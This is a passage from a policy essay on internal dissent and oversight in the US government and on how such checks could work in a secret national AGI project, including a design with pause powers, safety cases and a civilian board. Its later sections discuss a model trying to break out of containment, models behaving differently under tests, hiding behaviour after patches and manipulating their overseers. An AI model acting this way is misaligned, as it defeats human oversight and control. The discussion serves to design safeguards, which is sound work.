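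The NRC's process is supposed to settle who is right. The objector can suggest panel members, and one of them should normally get a seat. The chair can't be the objector's boss or the boss's boss. Before investigating, the panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the objector to agree to it, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a weaker version of the objection. An objector who wants confidentiality can work through a surrogate. However, the panel's report doesn't bind the manager who makes the decision.

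A full review and appeal at the NRC would take about ten months even if everyone met the time goals. That may be acceptable for a reactor that will run for decades, and leaders can act sooner if safety is at immediate risk, but it would be much too slow for a disputed targeting system in a war. Even the short end of the State Department's range, 30 working days or about 42 calendar days, is longer than the 38 days of strikes in Iran for which officials counted Maven's targets. NASA usually deals with this problem by putting the disputed decision on hold, though managers can go ahead if they formally accept the risk.

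Another part of the State Department manual has a simpler rule for routine paperwork. If offices can't agree on a proposal, the office in charge must show the dissenting memo to the superior who will decide. Under a rule like this, William Lucas might have learned of the Thiokol engineers' objections before the Challenger launch. The rule takes little effort to follow, and it doesn't depend on a junior official deciding to go over a manager's head.

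### Do these routes change decisions?

Staff rarely use either route. The State Department averaged almost nine dissent messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977, according to Berndt and Holzer. The NRC, a much smaller agency, received just over three differing opinions a year from 2010 to 2018. It received almost 15 objections a year through a separate process for challenging drafts. Staff may be more willing to challenge a decision before their managers have defended it in public, and the draft process also takes less work.

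Low use of dissent channels is hard to interpret. Some former officials told the Project On Government Oversight that staff didn't need the channels because they could disagree informally. Others said staff were afraid to use them or thought it was futile. If both accounts are partly right, an agency where staff disagree openly could report the same number of dissents as one where they are afraid to.

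Some objections have succeeded. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes complained that overlapping offices were confusing policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan, and his message reportedly led the department to rethink its approach. In 2019 the NRC first rejected an employee's objection about reactor fuel, then clarified its policies after he appealed. That case is a good argument for allowing appeals, because without one the rejection would have been final.

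Failures seem more common at the State Department, at least on large questions. About five years after the invasion of Iraq, Joseph Cassidy used the channel to challenge the embassy's political strategy there. He later heard informally that his memo had merit but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". In 2017 over 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's first travel ban. The White House press secretary said they "should either get with the program or they can go".

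*Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026) reports that ten officers sent a cable in March 2025 opposing the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, and that the secretary of state publicly denied the cable existed. The government closed the agency that summer. The diplomats' professional association gave the officers an award.

Berndt and Holzer say that dissent messages do influence policy, sometimes years later. Both worked at the State Department, and Holzer had overseen its dissent channel, so they knew it well but also had reason to defend it. Their claim is plausible, since leaders may absorb an argument without admitting it, but their recent examples are still classified, so outsiders can't check it. There is much better evidence about the NRC's process, because objectors there can ask for their case to be published, with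 or without their names.

### The cost to the objector

Both agencies forbid retaliation. Under the State Department's rules, an evaluation may not criticise an employee for using the Dissent Channel, and offenders may face discipline. But two ambassadors who retaliated still kept their posts. In 1978 a grievance board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, for using the channel. The board removed bad ratings from Purcell's file but imposed no penalty on the ambassador, who stayed for another three years. In 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had opposed a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin. The secretary of state reprimanded her.

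In a 2016 survey of people at the NRC who had filed differing opinions, every respondent reported some harm, such as missing out on meetings or losing responsibilities. In a 2013 survey, 75 per cent of those who had objected to drafts said it had led to a worse performance rating. Both surveys covered few people and recorded what objectors believed, not what an investigator had established. Some objectors may have received poor ratings for other reasons. But even a mistaken fear of retaliation can stop people from speaking up. In a 2015 survey of the whole agency, 20 per cent of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

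The most worrying case is that of Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who thought the agency was ignoring the danger to a reactor if a large dam upstream failed. In 2012 he sent an unclassified report to several congressional offices. The law protects reports to Congress, but the agency's inspector general, who was supposed to protect objectors, asked the Justice Department to investigate him for computer fraud. Prosecutors declined to bring a case, and Criscione kept his job.

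Officials who object bear most of the harm from objecting, even though the public gets most of the benefit. Suppose an engineer knows that a fault will kill ten people and thinks an objection has a one in ten chance of getting it fixed. Objecting would save one life on average, so the public should want the engineer to speak. But the engineer may see a 90 per cent chance that the objection will fail and a likely end to their career. Protection can reduce the harm to objectors, and rewards can help make up for it. One part of NASA gives its highest award, which includes cash, to engineers who dissent to protect the integrity of their work.

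### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower law protects most federal employees who reasonably believe they are exposing illegality, serious waste or mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to the public. An employee who merely thinks a lawful policy is unwise often has no protection. Dissent channels are meant for disagreements like this, but the federal office that handles reprisal complaints told the Project On Government Oversight that it was "untested" whether the law protects someone for using one.

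Staff at intelligence agencies such as the CIA and NSA come under separate rules. Under a 1998 law, an employee with an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to send the complaint to the congressional intelligence committees. A later presidential directive and a 2014 law forbid reprisals against staff who report through approved routes. Employees mostly have to seek a remedy from inspectors general and agency heads, not courts.

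In 2019 the intelligence inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence held it back on advice that the law on such complaints did not cover it. The procedure eventually got the complaint to Congress, but only because the inspector general was willing to tell its committees that the director was withholding it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

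Contractors have their own rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a law, made permanent in 2016, that protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That law excludes intelligence agencies, whose contractors got separate protection in 2018. An AI company's engineer who raised the same concern about the same model could therefore be covered by one law when working for the Army and another when working for the NSA.

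Losing a security clearance can end an official's career in classified work. Congress has banned the use of clearances for reprisals, but Davenport's *Executive Control of Official Facts and the Limits of Constitutional Accountability* explains that the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* left clearance decisions largely beyond the courts' review.

The requirement for a "specific" danger fits AI badly. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that developers will lose control of the next model, and that 50,000 people would die if they did. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but the tester can't say when or how the accident would happen, and well-informed colleagues may put the chance at nearly zero. A cracked pressure vessel that will almost certainly kill five people is a much smaller danger, but it is easier to describe as specific.

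Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting people who have a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Existing law already uses a reasonable-belief test, but under this proposal employees would no longer need to identify a specific danger. Some informed people think almost any progress in AI makes a catastrophe more likely, so a test this loose could protect the disclosure of nearly any secret. Congress could reduce that problem by applying the looser test only to reports made to an inspector general or a cleared congressional committee, and keeping a stricter test for disclosures to the press.

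### Watchdogs and military lawyers since 2025

A ban on retaliation needs somebody to enforce it. Four days after returning to office in January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Pentagon and the State Department. The law required him to give Congress detailed reasons and 30 days' notice, which would have given it time to object, but he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate them, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

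Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independent advice of the services' chief lawyers, but it does less to protect those lawyers from removal. Their successors can still say that a strike or a weapon is unlawful, but they know that their predecessors were removed.

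Smaller protections have also become less certain. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026) still says that staff may use the Dissent Channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". Under the 1998 rules, the chair of a staff body called the Open Forum monitored the channel. Since April 2025, the department's manual entry on the Open Forum has said only that it is under review, so it is unclear who monitors the channel now.

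Nobody seems to have measured whether the dismissals have led officials to report fewer problems. Counting complaints would not settle the question, because a fall could mean less wrongdoing or more fear. *Union Says U.S. Diplomats Are Withholding Candid Analysis*, a Particle News summary, reports that the diplomats' association described widespread self-censorship and said the State Department had recalled some diplomats after unwelcome analysis. The association did not say how many were recalled, and the department replied that the secretary of state values candid insights. This is weak evidence that the dismissals had a large effect, though it would be surprising if they had none.

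A better test would be to ask the same staff the same questions each year, such as whether they had noticed a serious problem and whether they had reported it. The share of noticed problems that went unreported would show whether a lack of reports reflected fear or good conduct, provided that staff trusted the survey to be anonymous.

### Apparent agreement in China

In China the armed forces belong to the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping has the final say as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands them. Chinese defence experts do discuss the problems of military AI in print. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found worries about data, testing and whether commanders could trust the systems. But writing about these problems is much safer than questioning whether China should pursue military AI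 at all, and foreigners know little about what officers tell Xi in private.

Officers have good reason to be careful. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, who had run its political work. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of another vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Of the seven members who had joined the commission in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who handles discipline, had escaped the purges by then. The official accusations were of corruption and disloyalty, and no public evidence links them to a dispute over AI.

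Still, the purges make public agreement much less informative. If 99 per cent of officers who like an AI plan would endorse it in public, and so would 95 per cent of those who privately doubt it, supporters are only 1.04 times as likely as doubters to endorse it. A critical article is better evidence of private views because it carries some risk, although an editor may have published it because leaders wanted to fix that particular problem.

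The silence in China's army suggests that Xi may have trouble learning about faults, because his officers have the same reasons to withhold bad news from him as from foreigners. The evidence doesn't show that the army is united behind rapid deployment, or that it hides a faction that wants to slow down, but American planners could easily read the silence either way.

American officials can object more freely than Chinese officers. The dismissed inspectors general could sue, win a ruling and criticise the president in public. But the same reasoning applies to any agency that removes people for unwelcome advice.

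### Should unelected officials be able to resist?

In his well-known paper *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), the law professor Neal Katyal argued that Congress had become a weak check on presidents, especially in national security, so the executive branch needed to check itself. His proposals included agencies with overlapping responsibilities, required reviews of one agency's plans by another, job protection for civil servants and a neutral official to settle disputes between agencies. He later called such internal checks "essential to preserving our founders' vision of government".

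Defenders of presidential control reply that voters choose the president but not an agency's lawyers or testers. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomed a ruling that lets any president remove people who exercise executive power. Defenders also argue that if six officials can each stop a weapon, voters may not know whom to blame when soldiers die for lack of it. Officials can also be wrong, or can use safety as a pretext for protecting their own office.

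The Supreme Court sided with the president in the case Smith was discussing. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without any of the reasons the law required. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six justices held that Congress could not protect her from such a dismissal, and overruled a 1935 precedent. The majority relied partly on Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". It reasoned that officials must be accountable to the president so that voters can hold him responsible for what they do.

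According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the three dissenting justices argued that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that its early history is more mixed than the majority claimed. They also criticised the exception for the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their removal protection in a separate ruling the same day.

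The decision probably lets the president dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. That matters for the NRC because its commissioners hear some appeals from dissenting staff. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that Trump had already fired one Democratic commissioner and required the White House to review the agency's draft rules.

The ruling affects the people who check AI weapons less directly. The senior reviewers at the Pentagon are political appointees or military officers and never had the kind of protection Slaughter lost. Career testers and lawyers have civil service protection, and the Court did not decide whether Congress can keep it. Gillian Metzger, a law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil servants, though other precedents still protect them.

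Congress, which is also elected, created the inspectors general and wrote the whistleblower laws. An official who uses them is therefore following one elected branch, even if the other objects, so the conflict isn't simply between elected leaders and unelected officials. The majority answers that Congress can't give away power that the Constitution assigns to the president. That is a serious argument about who can fire officials, but it doesn't show that officials should keep quiet while they still have their jobs.

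Elections are also a weak check on a secret programme. Voters can't punish a president for a classified AI system they have never heard of, and a second-term president won't face them again. Supporters of presidential control could fairly say that Congress should do the checking instead, because its members still face elections, but Congress often depends on insiders to tell it what to look for.

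Dissent can strengthen a president's control. A president who hasn't heard about a fault can't decide what to do about it, and James Comey thought in 2004 that nobody had given Bush a full explanation of the legal objections. The existing channels for dissent don't let staff disobey. Holzer tells diplomats to be ready to carry out a policy they opposed or to choose another path, such as changing posts or resigning. That kind of dissent conflicts little with an elected president's authority, but the conflict is real when officials can block a decision and the president can't remove them.

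Congress can still slow a decision without protecting anyone's job. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general rules for agency procedure, and suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority on commissions. By analogy, Congress could require three named officials to sign before the military fields an autonomous weapon. A president could dismiss an official who refused, but would have to find a replacement willing to sign, and the refusal would be on record. Presidents would probably object that such a law interferes with their command of the armed forces, and *Slaughter* does not settle that question.

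Secret delay is much harder to defend than open refusal. An official who deliberately loses a file or invents another test takes a decision away from the elected leader, for reasons nobody can examine. The same objection applies to officials who support a programme, such as the unelected army officers who held on to Leo Szilard's petition in 1945.

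## Could internal checks work in a secret national AGI project?

Internal checks depend on people who can understand a programme and whose help its leaders need. A secret national AGI project could have too few such people. Even staff with the right clearances would find the models hard to understand, and improved models could take over work that leaders now need officials to do. No such project is publicly known, so the evidence consists of arguments, proposals and comparisons with older programmes.

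### The double black box

A system is a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Many AI models are black boxes, and secrecy makes national security decisions a black box to outsiders too. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the combination a "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, which summarises her 2025 book, she warns that it will become harder to check the executive branch and that officials won't fully understand the decisions they make.

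A government lawyer who has to decide whether a surveillance tool is lawful, for example, needs to know what data it was trained on and how it fails. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel 2025), a review of Deeks's book, highlights Deeks's point that lawyers will struggle to trace that data, especially when a contractor trained the system. In the surveillance dispute of 2004, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith could read the secret legal opinions and see what John Yoo had left out. Lawyers reviewing an opaque model may have no comparable document to read.

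Leaks become less useful for a similar reason. A reporter can see what is wrong from a memo that authorises unlawful spying, but even the employee who could leak a page of test scores may not understand it. Tension between agencies may also weaken. Two agencies check each other best when they have separate information and analysts. If both consult the same model, their agreement is little better than one opinion. A very secret project might also exclude one of them altogether.

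In some ways, however, a model is easier to examine than an official. Testers can give it the same case a thousand times, change one detail each time and keep a complete record. It also can't decline an interview, as several officials did when inspectors general investigated the 2004 dispute. But these advantages help only people with access to the model, and they help much less if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

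Deeks proposes a law like the one for covert operations, which would regulate high-risk national security AI and require reports to Congress. Several agencies would also jointly review the riskiest tools. Patel doubts that reporting rules written for separate operations would suit an AI system that runs all day in the background. That objection seems weaker for an AGI project, because a large training run has a start date and somebody must decide to begin it.

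Deeks also hopes that technology companies and foreign allies will act as outside checks. Patel thinks the companies are unlikely to restrain agencies whose use of AI they are promoting. If a national project absorbed the companies, they could no longer act as outside checks at all.

### When leaders need fewer people

Leaders who want to abuse their power usually need help from soldiers, analysts and engineers, any of whom may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently capable AI could replace these people. The paper is mainly about a small group seizing control of a country, but the same reasoning applies to lesser abuses. In 2004, Robert Mueller's threat to withdraw the FBI from the surveillance programme was effective because the programme needed the FBI, and it would have been less effective if software could have done the bureau's share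 of the work.

A smaller staff also makes exposure less likely. Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, says in his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that 20 people using Project Maven can do work that once took 2,000. Suppose one employee in a thousand would report an unlawful order. The chance of having at least one such person would be about 86 per cent in a staff of 2,000 and about 2 per cent in a staff of 20.

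This argument has limits, because people would still have to guard the buildings, repair the chips and keep the power on. An AGI project would also depend until quite late on its best engineers, who might each gain influence as the rest of the staff shrank. AI could also act as a check. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and models can't be pressured with the loss of a pension, as officials can. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. Governments may not want it either, since the Pentagon defended its ban on Anthropic partly by arguing that the company might build hidden refusals into Claude.

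Rozenshtein's own argument is about the president's control over the staff who remain. A president can't supervise nearly three million employees, so most make decisions with little direction from the top. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, which officials would have to consult before acting. White House staff would periodically show the president a sample of its answers and correct it. He argues that officials' slowness and independence, which presidents tend to see as a defect, protect the country from tyranny.

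Goldsmith, now a law professor, raised several objections in a conversation with Rozenshtein published as *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He said a president's preferences may be too unstable to copy. President Trump had said he would not have wanted the second of two American strikes on a boat in September 2025, but Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it, which rather supports Goldsmith's point. Goldsmith also argued that officials learn new facts by debating, and he doubted that the government could build such a system within three to five years. And he asked why it would be bad for an elected president to control unelected staff if the AI obeyed the law.

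Rozenshtein replied that the model would only have to represent the president better than the existing chain of subordinates does, and that even a 10 per cent increase in the president's power would matter. He conceded that nobody quite knows how to make AI follow the law. The dispute is partly about timing. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to reach the federal workforce "sooner or later", under this administration or another.

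For a secret AGI project, the more serious danger seems to be that staff would no longer be needed. Rozenshtein accepts that a model of the president's wishes would add least where the president is already paying attention, and a president would surely pay attention to a race for AGI.

### A design for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse makes the most detailed proposal for checks inside such a project, but takes no position on whether the US government should start one. The first step is for technical teams to report to the project's leaders. They would do so at regular intervals, such as every quarter, whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a prepared list, and each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set amount. When Hastings-Woodhouse was writing, OpenAI's safety policy set that amount at a doubling, Anthropic's at a fourfold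 increase and Google DeepMind's at a sixfold one. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI's rule would produce six reports, Anthropic's three and DeepMind's two.

Teams would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to justify stopping the work. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

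A project could let any member of its technical staff stop a training run, much as Toyota lets workers stop a production line by pulling a cord. For less urgent concerns, staff could use a dissent process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous.

The technical team would have to present a safety case to a board of civilian experts at four kinds of checkpoint. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The burden of proof is on the developers, just as a nuclear reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Congress would give the board legal power to refuse, and a supermajority would have to approve each step. The last column below is inferred from the order of the stages.

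| Checkpoint | What the board decides | Evidence it could have |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Whether to start the main training run | Plans, and tests of earlier models |
| After pre-training | Whether to start post-training, which improves particular skills and adds safety features | First tests of the new model |
| Before internal deployment | Whether staff may use the model, for instance to speed up research | Tests of the finished model |
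| Before each expansion of permissions | Whether the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power | Tests and a record of its use inside the project |

Unlike the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons, these checkpoints begin before the model exists.

Two other teams would support the board. An audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the methods worked. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, but would not decide how to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 National Research Council report, which warned that mixing the estimate with the decision can distort both. That report did not recommend separate staff, because separate teams might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse would still separate them, given the stakes, and proposes weekly meetings between the teams.

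### One alarming result, from technician to board

Suppose a technician on the night shift finds that a model in post-training has tried to break out of its closed environment. The technician asks a designated contact to stop the run, which the contact can approve alone. Senior staff take turns as the contact, and whoever is on duty must not interact with the model, in case it has become good at manipulating people.

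Within an hour, the technician writes to the audit and risk teams to justify the pause. If the ability to break out is on the reportable list, the result also goes to the project's leaders through the emergency channel. If the threat looks credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch must consider it within several more hours. The board would know within about a day, whereas a full dissent and appeal at the nuclear regulator takes about ten months.

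The engineers may meanwhile want to fix the problem themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against hasty patches, because training a model to stop showing a behaviour can teach it to hide the behaviour instead. If a manager accepts such a patch, the technician can file a dissent. But the surrogate would offer little protection by then, because the contact and probably the whole shift would know who had stopped the run.

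If the staff couldn't resolve the problem, the board would have to decide whether training could resume. The technical team would present a safety case explaining why the model had tried to break out and why it would not do so again. The audit team would look for weaknesses in that argument, and the risk team would give its estimate of the risk. Training would resume only if a supermajority of the board voted for it.

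The design is less clear about what happens if nobody decides. The longer a pause lasts, the more senior the people who must approve it, which could mean that the run restarts unless somebody extends the pause. But the team must also make a safety case before resuming. The project's rules should state that once a pause has reached the board, the run stays off until enough members vote to restart it. This would prevent the kind of shift in the burden of proof that preceded the Challenger launch.

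### Who appoints and removes the board?

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The design leaves the size of the supermajority open, but on a board of five it would take at least four votes, so one party's members could not approve a step alone and any two members could block it.

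Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, a president could probably dismiss the two who objected. If the law counted only the members still in office, the remaining three could approve the step unanimously. If it required four votes regardless of vacancies, the president would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement willing to vote yes. Congress should therefore write a fixed number of votes into the law. A cooperative Senate could still confirm a loyal replacement quickly, and a president might argue that no board can overrule the commander-in-chief.

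Choosing the experts is also difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew more saw the risk very differently from those who knew less. The design would select board members for this knowledge, which is reasonable because they can't judge arguments they have never encountered. But opponents could fairly say that whoever defines expertise largely determines how cautious the board will be.

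### Do the reviewers depend on the same tests?

The technical team, the auditors, the risk team and the board could all be relying on tests that the project ran on its own model. If the model behaves well only when it detects a test, all four may be wrong together, and requiring four votes instead of three does little to prevent that. The first checkpoint is an exception because there is no model to test yet.

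The audit team is best placed to deal with this. It could have direct access to the model and write tests that the developers never see. It could also train a model to misbehave and check whether the usual tests catch it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent research groups such as METR, which has tested models for AI companies, though a national project might have hired many of the same people to build its models.

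Hastings-Woodhouse would let the risk team use the project's own models to forecast catastrophe, if the board agreed. This would make the shared error worse, because a model that was hiding something, or a closely related model, could then help to estimate how dangerous it was. The risk team would do better to use an older model from another developer, even if its forecasts were less accurate.

Human reviewers may also run out of time. If AI made research 30 times faster, a board that had three months between checkpoints would have three days. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people might then need 30 times as many hours to supervise the research, and so proposes a hard limit on the acceleration.

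### False alarms and sabotage

Giving every technician the power to stop a project worries impatient managers, and also security officials, because a spy could use it to slow the work. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, which the audit or risk team would have to review quickly. But if a model could escape human control within minutes, even a quick review might be too slow. The design therefore allows some risk of sabotage but limits it by requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour.

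That limit greatly affects how much training time the project would lose. If 500 people could stop a run and each did so by mistake once every five years, there would be 100 false alarms a year. The project would lose about 1 per cent of its training time if each lasted an hour, but 27 per cent if each lasted a day. It would lose about 4 per cent to a saboteur who forced a one-hour pause every day, and colleagues would soon notice who kept doing it. A more likely problem than sabotage is that people would stop taking alarms seriously after dozens of false ones, so the project would need to record the cause of each one and correct faulty tests.

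A single contact could also fail to stop a dangerous run. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep the data centre disconnected from outside networks, so even the president would have to order a halt through this person, who might be asleep, bribed or reluctant. Two contacts would be safer, as long as either could stop the run alone. Stopping training would not shut down an earlier model that staff are already using, or a copy that has left the data centre, so the project would need a separate way to do that.

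### Pressure from a rival state

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed the design strictly would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Leaders would find a pause hard to accept if they thought China was about to build AGI first.

Their fear could be justified. Suppose, as an invented example, that continuing now carries a 5 per cent chance of losing control of the AI, and that another six months of safety work would reduce it to 2 per cent. Suppose also that a less careful rival would run a 10 per cent risk if it finished first. Waiting is then safer only if the chance that the delay lets the rival win is below 37.5 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance, waiting carries a total risk of 3.6 per cent, but at 50 per cent the total rises to 6 per cent, which is higher than the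 risk of continuing.

A modest error about the rival's progress could therefore reverse a decision that the board's experts had otherwise got right. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. She also thinks Western observers have overestimated China's AI progress in the past. The design gives this intelligence work to a body separate from the builders, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. But the suggested home for that body is the Defense Department, which might want the AI as much as the builders do. An intelligence agency with no part in the project would have less reason to exaggerate.

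The board is supposed to judge only whether a step is technically safe, leaving strategy to others. This would keep a handful of experts from running foreign policy, but someone else, almost certainly the president, would have to decide whether a 5 per cent risk is worth taking to stay ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that technical and strategic decisions overlap. A president who lost patience could press Congress to change the law or replace the board's members.

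Reducing the pressure may be the better remedy. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate, less secret programme to develop technology that would let the United States and China each check whether the other was keeping an agreement to slow down. The two countries would need this technology before the crisis, and some of it could take years to develop.

### One project or several?

If several companies build AGI, each has competitors who understand the technology well enough to expose its faults. A single project would depend much more on its own staff to expose them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) assesses how a single project would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

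A single project would have no Western competitors to beat. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the project could apply one set of limits to all its work, whereas Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer overtook it. Forethought replies that regulation could also restrain competing companies, and that companies sometimes compete to look safer.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own resources in response, and a project founded to beat China would be politically difficult to pause.

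A single project would probably also be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer sites to protect and could use the government's best security. Several projects may be only as secure as the weakest. If five projects each had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 per cent. Forethought points out that a single project would attract more determined attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. In this example, though, the single project would be the worse choice only if its own chance of losing a model were above 41 per cent, more than four times that of each of the five.

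Having several projects also brings back the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic one may go first. But one careful company might discover a good safety method and share it with the rest.

The strongest argument against a single project is that it would give too much power to whoever ran it. Forethought expects it to work more closely with the president than competing companies would. Fewer outside experts would be in a position to detect whether a model was secretly loyal to its makers. Rules could require the project to sell access to its AI, but its leaders could later drop those rules. Companies with competitors have to sell their products to survive. The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that governing a single dominant project could be "the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history", and that several projects would ease much of the concern.

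Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, partly because it puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many other estimates. It stresses how uncertain its conclusion is. Barnett and Scher are far more worried about that kind of catastrophe, and rate the risk as high under both a national project and lightly regulated private development. They think private development carries a higher risk of misuse but a lower risk of war and lasting authoritarian rule. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree that a single project's power is a serious problem.

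Forethought also describes a compromise in which several companies keep developing AI but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This seems the most promising arrangement for internal checks because the central body could question experts from competing companies instead of relying on one developer's account. However, it would have to review more projects, and the companies might lobby it together for looser rules.

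### What have governments adopted?

No government is publicly known to have adopted Hastings-Woodhouse's design or given a similar board power over AGI development. The Pentagon's new steering committee on advanced AI is supposed to propose policies, but it has no staff of its own and no power to stop a training run. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

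The nearest American equivalent concerns private companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, and Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

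When the Accord was signed, the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The AI-generated summary of The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions plans for a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but not whether the board could refuse anything.

Companies may still feel some pressure to keep a voluntary promise to this White House, since Anthropic's experience showed how much trouble an unhappy president can cause a company. That pressure lasts only while the president cares about the promise, and it could also push companies to go faster. The reported commitments were all made by the companies, so if the government took over their AGI work, the audits and internal controls would stay only if Congress or the new managers decided to keep them.
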